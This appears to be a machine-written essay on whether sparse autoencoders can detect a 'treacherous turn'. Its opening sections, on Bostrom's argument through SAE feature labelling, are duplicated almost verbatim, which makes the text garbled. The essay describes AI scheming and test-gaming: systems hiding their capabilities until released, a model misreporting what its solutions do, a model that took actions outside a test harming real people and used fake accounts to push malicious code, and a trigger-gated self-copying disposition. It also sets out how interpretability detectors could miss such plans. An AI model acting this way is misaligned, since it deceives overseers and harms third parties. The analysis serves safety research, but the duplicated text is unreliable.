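# Can sparse autoencoders detect a treacherous turn? What they reveal about abstract reasoning in language models

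## The treacherous turn and how a sparse autoencoder reads a model

A treacherous turn is the point at which an AI system that has cooperated with its overseers for strategic reasons begins to act against them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a language model into many pieces, called features, which researchers then try to name. Some researchers have hoped that these features would expose the plan behind a treacherous turn before the system acts on it. Whether they can depends on how a model represents such a plan, and on how much of the plan is still recognisable after it is split into features.

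### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Bostrom presents the idea as a story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book. Cars, trains and military robots run on increasingly capable AI. Occasionally one crashes or fires at the wrong people, investigators blame the software's poor judgment, and engineers respond with smarter software. Accidents become less common, and people conclude from a long record of real data that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group tests a far more general system in a sandbox (a closed test environment), sees its conduct improve as its intelligence grows, and lets it out.

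The data in the story are accurate, but the inference from them is wrong. A weak system with aims of its own does well by cooperating, since people can switch it off or retrain it. Once it is strong enough, it no longer needs their permission. The entry *Treacherous Turn* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, lists two abilities that bring about the change: taking by force what the system once had to trade for, and resisting operators who want to shut it down or alter its goals. The system's values can stay the same throughout, because the aims that led it to behave well when it was weak lead it to behave badly once it is strong.

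An obvious reply is to test for longer. The legal scholar Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, calls this the "empirical testing" objection. The idea is to keep the system in a box, run it through simulated situations many times, and release it only when it has behaved well in all of them. Bostrom's answer, as Danaher reports it, is that a capable enough system could work out that people are testing it and behave well until they release it. It could also hide how capable it has become.

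An example with invented numbers shows why more tests don't help against that. Of 100 AI systems, 70 are sound, 20 have ordinary faults that make them fail one test in ten, and 10 have hidden aims and behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. Each system takes 50 tests. The chance that a faulty system passes all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent, so testing removes almost all of the 20. The 70 sound systems pass, and so do the 10 with hidden aims, provided they recognise every test. The systems with hidden aims were one in ten of the original group, but they are about one in eight of those that pass.

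Danaher, who sympathises with people worried about AI risk, sees a drawback in Bostrom's answer. He compares it to the position of sceptical theists, who hold that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Both positions block the inference from how things seem to how they are, and Danaher doubts that any amount of good behaviour would satisfy Bostrom. His objection is strong if behaviour is the only evidence available, but much weaker if some other observation can distinguish a sound system from one that is pretending.

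That gave safety researchers a reason to look inside models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that a model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit because deceit is the very behaviour testers are trying to find. Relying on it is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. In the long run, he hopes for a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as many other faults.

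Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim while pretending to share the overseers' aims. Strategic deception means deliberately causing a false belief because it serves a goal. A model that reports success on a task it knows it failed, in order to get its code approved, deceives strategically, though it may have no aim beyond that approval. A schemer could go months without making a false statement if honest work earns trust. Ordinary error is neither scheming nor strategic deception. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle because its training text had the wrong year also causes a false belief, but not deliberately or to serve a goal. Such an error can have exactly the same wording as a lie.

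Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly, and two of his variants matter for detecting one in advance. In the first, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. It pursues this goal by being helpful, without any deception, until it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before that discovery, there is no plan to detect. If the AI is still too weak to act on the idea, it may then hide it, and from that point there is a plan to detect. In the second variant, an AI malfunctions on purpose to deceive the engineers who will shut it down and examine it. They come away with a false, reassuring insight that makes them trust the next system more.

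### What there is to read inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, each about the size of a short word. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector, using a part called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model holds at one layer and one token.

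*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of sparse autoencoders that Alibaba's Qwen team released for its own language models, covers one model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation vector. A text of 1,000 tokens produces 64,000 of these vectors in that model, or about 330 million unlabeled numbers.

The natural first step is to look at the numbers one at a time. Researchers call a single unit of a network a neuron, and in early work on image models some neurons had a clear meaning. Amodei mentions a car detector that combined other visual signals with wheel detectors active below the car. Neurons in language models mostly don't have one clear meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. There is even less reason to expect single numbers in the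 residual stream to have a meaning, because one could transform all the vectors, undo the transformation in the weights that come next, and get a model that behaves identically but whose individual numbers are completely different. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word vectors, and it also holds for the residual stream.

Their explanation for neurons with many meanings is superposition. The network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to fit five concepts of differing importance into two dimensions. When the concepts were mostly present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time,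 the network kept four, arranged as two pairs with opposite directions within each pair. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one concept is active at strength 1, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, and a reading along either of the two far directions gives about −0.81. A threshold that sets low and negative readings to zero leaves only the right concept. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are active at the same time, their vectors add up to one that points exactly along the direction between them. The reading there is 0.62, while the two active concepts read only 0.19 each, so the network would register the wrong concept and miss both active ones. Superposition therefore works as long as such collisions are rare, which means each concept must be inactive most of the time.

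A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with n, so a vector of several thousand numbers can hold very many concepts with little interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active concepts than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts, and far fewer concepts than possible patterns of active concepts. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what one should generalise from their toy networks to real ones, such as large language models.

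### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one could try to recover the stock by searching for a set of directions that expresses every activation as a short sum. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, which holds one number per feature:

z = f(W_e x + b_e)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

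x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Here W_e and W_d are matrices of weights, b_e and b_d are vectors of constants, and f is often the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in the model's activation space. A feature is one such direction, and the matching entry of z is its level of activity. All the columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and constants, over a great many activations from ordinary text, to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

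‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term adds up the activity of all the features, weighted by the constant λ. Training the SAE does not change the language model.

The second term is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can usually rebuild an activation in infinitely many ways, and reconstruction alone doesn't favor any of them. Suppose the activation is x = (3, 4) and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild x perfectly at strengths 3 and 4, with a sparsity penalty of 7. The third direction alone also rebuilds it perfectly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with a penalty of 5. If the third direction has strength t (up to 5) and the other two make up the rest, the penalty is 7 − 0.4t,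 so the loss falls as t rises. This is true whether the language model treats (3, 4) as one thing or as two, which is how abstract structure can get lost.

The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate how active a feature is, which researchers call shrinkage. In the same example, suppose λ = 1 and only the third direction is active, at strength s. The loss is then (5 − s)² + s, which is smallest at s = 4.5 rather than 5. The SAE therefore rebuilds (2.7, 3.6), because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error.

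The encoder's task is also harder than the example suggests, because it computes the whole code in one pass instead of searching through combinations. If its weights copied the three directions, with no constants, it would return 3, 4 and 5. All three features would be active, and the decoder would rebuild (6, 8), twice the target. Training has to find weights and constants that keep the redundant features inactive.

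The Top-K variant keeps the k largest entries of the code, sets the rest to zero, and drops the λ term from the loss. With k = 1 in the example, it would keep the 5, discard the 3 and the 4, and rebuild x exactly, with no shrinkage. But someone has to choose k in advance, and the same limit applies to every activation, whether simple or complicated.

The best-known trial of the method on a commercial model is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024). It trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. It used the loss above, but multiplied each feature's activity by the length of its direction in the penalty. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by making the activity tiny and the direction long. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were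 active, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The rest, up to 35%, was reconstruction error, which no feature describes. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the 34 million features never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, so roughly 12 million were in use.

Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than their dictionaries contained. With current methods, finding them all in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

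### How a feature gets its label, and how steering tests it

A trained SAE produces a set of directions, called features, identified only by number. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record where the feature is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. Doing this by hand for millions of features is impractical, so a second language model usually writes each feature's label. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) labeled all 36,864 features of an SAE on one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. They processed 1.7 million sentences, kept the 16 contexts in which each feature was most active, marked the active token in each, and asked GPT5-mini for a short description.

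Some of the labels are clear, such as one for keyboard keys and shortcuts. Others mix seemingly unrelated items. The label for feature 11714 describes short identifier-like tokens, then lists file extensions, the M in M.V.P., and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The instructions to GPT5-mini may contribute to this, since they required it to begin with "This neuron captures..." and gave it no way to answer that the contexts have nothing in common.

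Templeton and colleagues checked labels more closely on four features with straightforward meanings. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate from 0 to 3 how well the label fitted the text at roughly 1,000 points where each feature was active. The labels fitted well where the features were strongly active, but less well where they were weakly active. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They found it much harder to measure how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present. I expect anyone evaluating a detector to measure this too.

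## The treacherous turn and how a sparse autoencoder reads a model

A treacherous turn is the point at which an AI system that has cooperated with its overseers for strategic reasons begins to act against them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate features, which researchers then try to name. Some researchers have hoped that these features would expose the plan behind a treacherous turn before the system acts on it. Whether they can depends on how a model represents such a plan and how much of the plan is still recognisable in the features.

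### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Bostrom explains the idea through a story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book. Cars, trains and military robots run on increasingly capable AI. Now and then one crashes or fires at the wrong people, investigators blame the software's poor judgment, and engineers make it smarter. Accidents become less common, and people conclude from a long record of real data that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group tests a far more general system in a sandbox (a closed test environment), finds that it behaves better as it gets smarter, and releases it.

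The data in the story are accurate, but the inference from them fails. A system with aims of its own does well by cooperating while it is weak, since people can switch it off or retrain it, but it no longer needs their permission once it is strong. The entry *Treacherous Turn* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, lists two abilities that bring about the change: taking by force what the system once had to trade for, and resisting operators who want to shut it down or alter its goals. The system's conduct can then turn from good to bad without any change in its values.

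In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar Danaher discusses the "empirical testing" objection, which holds that longer testing could expose a treacherous turn. Testers would keep the system in a box, run it through simulated situations many times, and release it only if it behaved well in all of them. Danaher reports Bostrom's answer that a capable enough system could work out that people are testing it and behave well until they let it out. It could also hide how capable it has become.

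An example with invented numbers shows why more tests don't help against a treacherous turn. Of 100 AI systems, 70 are sound, 20 have ordinary faults that make them fail one test in ten, and 10 have hidden aims and behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. Each system takes 50 tests. A faulty system has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance of passing them all, about half a percent, so testing removes nearly all of the 20. The 70 sound systems pass, and so do the 10 with hidden aims, provided they recognise every test. The share of systems with hidden aims therefore rises from one in ten before testing to about one in eight among those that pass.

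Danaher has some sympathy for people worried about AI risk, but he sees a problem with Bostrom's answer. He compares it to the position of sceptical theists, who hold that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Both positions deny that we can infer how things are from how they seem, and it is not obvious to Danaher that any amount of good behaviour would satisfy Bostrom. His objection has force as long as behaviour is the only evidence, but it loses much of that force if some other observation can distinguish a safe system from one pretending to be safe.

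That gave safety researchers a reason to look inside models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, argues that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of deceit, because deceit is what testers are trying to find. He says relying on behaviour is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. In the long run, he hopes for a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults.

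Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim while pretending to share the overseers' aims. Strategic deception means deliberately causing a false belief because it serves a goal. A model that reports success on a task it knows it failed, in order to get its code approved, deceives strategically, though it may have no aim beyond that approval. A schemer could go months without making a false statement if honest work earns trust. An ordinary error can have the same wording as a lie, but it is neither scheming nor strategic deception. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle because its training text had the wrong year also causes a false belief, but not deliberately or to serve a goal.

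Bostrom warns against defining the treacherous turn too narrowly, and two of his variants matter for detection. In the first, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy is helpful, with no hidden intent, until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. There is no plan to detect before that discovery, but if the AI is still too weak to act on the idea, it may hide it, and then there is a plan to detect. In the second, an AI malfunctions on purpose to deceive the engineers who will examine it. They shut it down, study it, and draw a false, reassuring conclusion that makes them trust the next system more.

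### What there is to read inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector x, computes F from it, and outputs x + F. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. One part of the layer, called attention, also brings in information from earlier tokens when computing F. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token.

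*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of sparse autoencoders that Alibaba's Qwen team released for its own language models, covers one model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation vector. A text of 1,000 tokens produces 64,000 activation vectors in that model, or about 330 million numbers, none of which are labeled.

The natural first step is to look at the numbers one at a time. Researchers call a single unit of a network a neuron, and in early work on image models some neurons had a clear meaning. Amodei mentions a car detector that combined wheel detectors active below the car with other visual signals. Looking at single neurons mostly fails in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. There is even less reason to expect single numbers in the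 residual stream to have a meaning, because one could transform all the vectors, undo the transformation in the weights that come next, and get a model that behaves identically but has completely different individual numbers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument for word vectors in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and it also holds for the residual stream.

They explain neurons with many meanings by superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. This is possible because a concept needs only a direction in the space of activations, and many neurons can share in that direction. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to fit five concepts of differing importance into two dimensions. When the concepts were mostly present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.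 When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one concept is active at strength 1, the reading along a neighbour's direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the reading along either of the two far directions is about −0.81. A threshold that sets low and negative readings to zero leaves only the correct concept. If two concepts that are not neighbours are active at the same time, however, their vectors add up to one that points exactly along the direction of the concept between them. The reading there is 0.62, while the two active concepts read only 0.19 each, so the network would register the inactive concept and miss both active ones. Superposition therefore works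 as long as such collisions are rare, which means each concept must be inactive most of the time.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with n. A vector of several thousand numbers can therefore represent a very large number of concepts with little interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active concepts than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts, and far fewer concepts than possible patterns of active concepts. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what one should generalise from their toy networks to real ones, such as large language models.

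### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one could try to recover the stock by searching for a set of directions that expresses every activation as a short sum. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, which holds one number per feature:

z = f(W_e x + b_e)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

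x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Here W_e and W_d are matrices of weights, b_e and b_d are vectors of constants, and f is often the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in the model's activation space. A feature is one such direction, and the matching entry of z is its level of activity. All the columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and constants, over a great many activations from ordinary text, to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

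‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term is the sum of all the features' activity, weighted by the constant λ. The language model stays unchanged.

The loss needs its second term, the sparsity penalty, to choose between reconstructions, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can usually rebuild an activation in infinitely many ways. Suppose the activation is x = (3, 4) and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild x perfectly at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7. The third alone also rebuilds it perfectly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), for a penalty of 5. If the third direction has strength t, between 0 and 5, and the other two make up the rest, the penalty is 7 − 0.4t, so the loss falls as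 t increases. This holds whether the language model itself treats (3, 4) as one thing or as two, so abstract structure can get lost.

As a side effect, the penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate how active a feature is, which researchers call shrinkage. In the same example, suppose λ = 1 and only the third direction is active, at strength s. The loss is then (5 − s)² + s, which is smallest at s = 4.5, not 5. The SAE rebuilds (2.7, 3.6), slightly short of the target, because the lower penalty outweighs the small error.

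The encoder's task is also harder than the example suggests, because it computes the whole code in one pass without searching through combinations. If its weights were copies of the three directions, with no constants, it would return 3, 4 and 5. All three features would be active, and the decoder would rebuild (6, 8), twice the target. Training has to find weights and constants that keep the redundant features inactive.

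The Top-K variant enforces sparsity more directly. It keeps the k largest entries of the code, sets the rest to zero, and drops the λ term from the loss. With k = 1 in the example, it would keep the 5, discard the 3 and the 4, and rebuild x exactly, with no shrinkage. But someone has to choose k in advance, and the same limit of k nonzero entries applies to every activation, whether it is simple or complicated.

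In May 2024, Anthropic published a prominent trial of the method on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They used the loss above, but multiplied each feature's activity by the length of its direction in the penalty. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the activity tiny and the direction long. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature describes. About 65% of the 34 million features never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were in use.

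Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought they had quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

### How a feature gets its label, and how steering tests it

A trained SAE gives each direction, or feature, a number but no description. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record where the feature is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so a second language model usually writes the labels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, labeled all 36,864 features of an SAE on one layer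 of SmolLM2, a small open model, this way. They processed 1.7 million sentences, kept the 16 contexts in which each feature was most active, marked the active token, and asked GPT5-mini for a short description.

Some of the labels are specific, such as one for keyboard keys and shortcuts. Others combine unrelated things. The label for feature 11714 describes short identifier-like tokens and then lists file extensions, the M in M.V.P., and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The instructions to GPT5-mini may be part of the reason, since they required it to begin with "This neuron captures..." and included no option to answer that the contexts have nothing in common.

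Templeton and colleagues checked the labels of four features with straightforward meanings more closely. For each feature, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted the text at roughly 1,000 points where the feature was active, on a scale from 0 to 3. The labels fitted where the features were strongly active, but less well where they were only weakly active. For example, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present. This matters at least as much for a detector, because a feature that means treachery every time it is active is of little use if it stays inactive through most treachery.

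New inputs can also show that a label is too narrow or too broad. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became active at a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. It did the same in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python, and it was not a general typo feature because it did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, and Templeton and colleagues settled on the label "errors in code". These tests show what activates the feature, but not whether the model uses it.

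For that, researchers use steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or removing it, and observing how behaviour changes. In the simplest form, *Qwen-Scope* replaces the vector x with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α is the strength, negative for suppression. Templeton and colleagues instead fixed the feature's activity at a multiple of the highest level they had observed. When they set the code-error feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a program that had no error. When they set the same feature well below zero, the model gave the output a faulty program would have produced without its fault. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When one of the Qwen team's models slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt,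 the team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text and stopped the mixing by suppressing it.

Results like these are good evidence that steering along the direction changes behaviour in the way its label implies. They are weaker evidence about what the feature does at its natural strength, because several of the interventions pushed it far above any activation in the text sample. Steering also doesn't test detection, since a feature could produce lies when researchers artificially increase its activation and still stay inactive when the model lies unprompted.

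### The deception features of 2024

Much of the hope of catching a treacherous turn this way comes from a few features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found separate features for coups and treacherous turns, biding time and hiding strength, influence and manipulation, and secrecy. These labels resemble the themes of Bostrom's chapter, but the passages that activated the features were more ordinary. The treacherous-turn feature was most active on text about a company that changes the terms once an acquisition is complete, platforms that introduce advertising after winning the market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession. The feature for biding time responded to text about a man who stayed silent for nearly ten years and an army not yet strong enough to fight.

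Steering the secrecy feature to five times its maximum also led Claude to plan, in a scratchpad meant for thinking out loud, to lie to the user and keep a secret.

In a small case study, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to "forget" a word. The model claimed to have done so, though it cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. Just before the answer, they found an active feature that they had labelled as internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. The result is suggestive but limited, because it comes from a single prompt and the first feature's label refers to dilemmas, not lying. It is also unclear whether the false claim was strategic deception. The model may have said it had forgotten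 simply because people usually go along with such a request.

Two properties of SAEs made it reasonable to hope that they could detect a treacherous turn. First, an SAE learns features without labelled examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier of activations, needs such examples, and none exist for a real treacherous turn. Second, SAE features often respond to a concept both in the abstract and in the concrete. The feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, became active on discussions of vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. Templeton and colleagues therefore reasoned that an SAE might pick up specific instances of a danger if its training text included abstract discussion of that danger, which is plentiful in the case of betrayal.

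The researchers wrote that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety, and they distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A model trained on many stories of betrayal will have features for betrayal whatever its own aims are. The text they used to train the SAEs also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, which is where a deployed model would deceive people.

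Two years later, *Qwen-Scope* covered every layer of seven models, with between 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer, of which 50 or 100 are active on any token. The 64-layer model has about 5.2 million features in total. Each SAE is much smaller than Anthropic's largest, but Anthropic's covered only the middle layer. For six of the seven models, the Qwen team trained the SAEs on the base version, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The team uses the features to steer outputs, compare benchmarks, classify toxic text, create training data and curb faults such as endless repetition, but does not list detecting deception as a use.

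### The proposed detector as a chain

A detector built from these parts has four stages: activation, decomposition, label and alarm. Every stage has to work, because later stages cannot recover a plan that an earlier one missed.

Every later step in detection works on the model's activations, so the plan has to leave a trace in them while the system is still cooperating, at a layer and token that somebody records. The AI that wants to make its sponsor happy and hasn't yet thought of using electrodes would leave no trace. If a model works out its plan only when an opportunity appears, the trace might come very late.

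The autoencoder must then represent that trace in its features. If the trace ends up in the reconstruction error, or is spread across dozens of features that also activate for other reasons, the activation may still contain the information, but no one reading the features will see it.

The label must accurately describe what the feature does in this model and in this situation. Passages about prosecutors and advertising platforms show what the treacherous-turn feature responds to in other people's writing, but not that it would become active when Claude has a plan of its own.

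The last part is the alarm, a rule that specifies which features count, how active they must be, and over how many tokens. It has to go off when a model is waiting for a chance to betray its overseers, but not when it is only summarising a story about betrayal, such as *Macbeth*.

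## What a model planning a treacherous turn would carry in its activations

The detector's first stage needs something in the activations that separates a model waiting to betray its overseers from one that is simply doing its job. Five obvious candidates are the concept of deception, a gap between what the model takes to be true and what it asserts, the belief that someone is testing it, a stored goal, and an explicit plan. All five also appear in innocent work, and a model heading for a treacherous turn could lack most of them until shortly before it acts.

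### Five candidate signals

The concept of deception is the easiest to look for because the text that models learn from is full of it. But it is active whenever the subject comes up, including when a model writes a thriller, explains a fraud case to a law student, or warns a user that an email is a scam. For example, the treacherous-turn feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to a prosecutor's broken promise. And while a scheming model is doing honest work, such as repairing a spreadsheet, it has no more use for the concept than any other model.

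A gap between belief and assertion is closer to what people mean by a lie. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case where looking for such a gap might have helped. In tests that offered a tempting shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. The model sounded so honest that peralice at first blamed the graders for flagging it. But the same gap appears when a model plays a character who is mistaken, argues an assigned side in a debate, or writes the wrong options for a multiple-choice exam.

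A gap between what a model represents and what it says can be harmful without being strategic. A sycophantic model may represent the right answer and still agree with a user's mistake. The essay *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025) doesn't count this as strategic deception, because a strategic deceiver would behave differently in different circumstances, and a purely sycophantic model lacks that flexibility. One activation doesn't show what the model would have done in other circumstances, and a schemer that works honestly until it turns has no gap to detect before then.

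Evaluation awareness, a model's internal belief that someone is testing it, looks more promising, since Bostrom's schemer depends on recognising tests. Anthropic already looks for this belief inside its models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect the belief to a concrete choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

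A model can notice that it is being tested without scheming. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude allow it to say that it suspects a test, as long as it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Suppose a model that isn't scheming shows evaluation awareness in 43% of its transcripts, and a scheming model shows it in all of them. Finding it in one transcript then multiplies the odds of scheming by 1/0.43, or about 2.3, which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 1 to 430.

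Whether the belief changes the model's conduct matters more, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this. In one experiment, peralice told the models, in a single line added to the prompt, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. A firmer answer would need interventions inside the model, such as steering against the belief.

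The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A model's belief that it is not being tested might be a better sign of a treacherous turn than its belief that it is, since a schemer that waits out its tests must at some point conclude that they are over. But every model that talks to a real user should also believe it is not being tested, so that belief alone would not identify a schemer.

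A model's stored goal could reveal a hidden aim directly, but only if the aim looks hostile. The goal of Bostrom's AI, to make its sponsor happy, looks harmless. The AISI exercise shows the same difficulty in a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access available. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, XenoSpectrum reports, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. A detector that read the model's goal in those runs would probably have found the one AISI had set.

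An explicit plan is the most specific of the five signals. If a model formatting a spreadsheet were also working out how to copy its own weights once monitoring stopped, an innocent explanation would be hard to find. But a novelist may ask for a scene in which an AI does this, and a model playing that character would represent its aim, concealment and opportunity in detail. A security team may also ask for a list of ways an AI could escape. Even planning a surprise party involves secrecy and timing.

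Unlike a model playing a role, a model planning a treacherous turn has a plan that will guide its own actions. A detector therefore has to identify who is hiding what from whom, and why. Finding features for "concealment", "overseer" and "later" active at the same token isn't enough to establish this.

### Three ways a model could hold a turn

How early a signal appears depends on how the model represents its plan for the turn. In the most familiar picture, the model repeatedly reasons through this plan. *Deceptive Alignment* describes a trained model that pursues its own goal and may plan around its programmers, which in the extreme case leads to a treacherous turn.

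Activations don't carry over from one conversation to the next, so a model planning a treacherous turn must either work the plan out again from its weights each time or leave itself notes. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) points out that current systems store their memories in text, which helps overseers, but future systems might store them as vectors.

A detector gets many chances to catch a plan that recurs across conversations. If it detects the plan only 1% of the time, and the plan comes up in 1,000 conversations, the chance of missing it every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But this assumes the misses are independent. If the SAE has no feature for the plan, it can miss the plan in all 1,000 conversations.

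A model could also hold the turn as a disposition in its weights that stays inactive until a trigger appears. A toy version needs only one unit, which computes

ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

Here a is 1 when the model represents that it has access to its own weights, b is 1 when it represents that nobody is watching, and both are otherwise 0. If only one condition holds, the sum is −0.5, so the unit outputs zero. If both hold, the unit outputs 0.5 and pushes the model towards copying itself. Until then, it adds nothing to the residual stream. A detector could still read a and b, but they wouldn't by themselves show that the model is treacherous, because an honest model also needs to represent what it has access to and who is watching.

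A real disposition would probably involve many units and might show slightly in the activations before the trigger. But an SAE whose training text never includes the trigger has no examples from which to learn a feature for what follows it. In a personal introduction to *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor writes that faults are usually much harder to catch when the model has no introspective awareness of them. The examples include isolated backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

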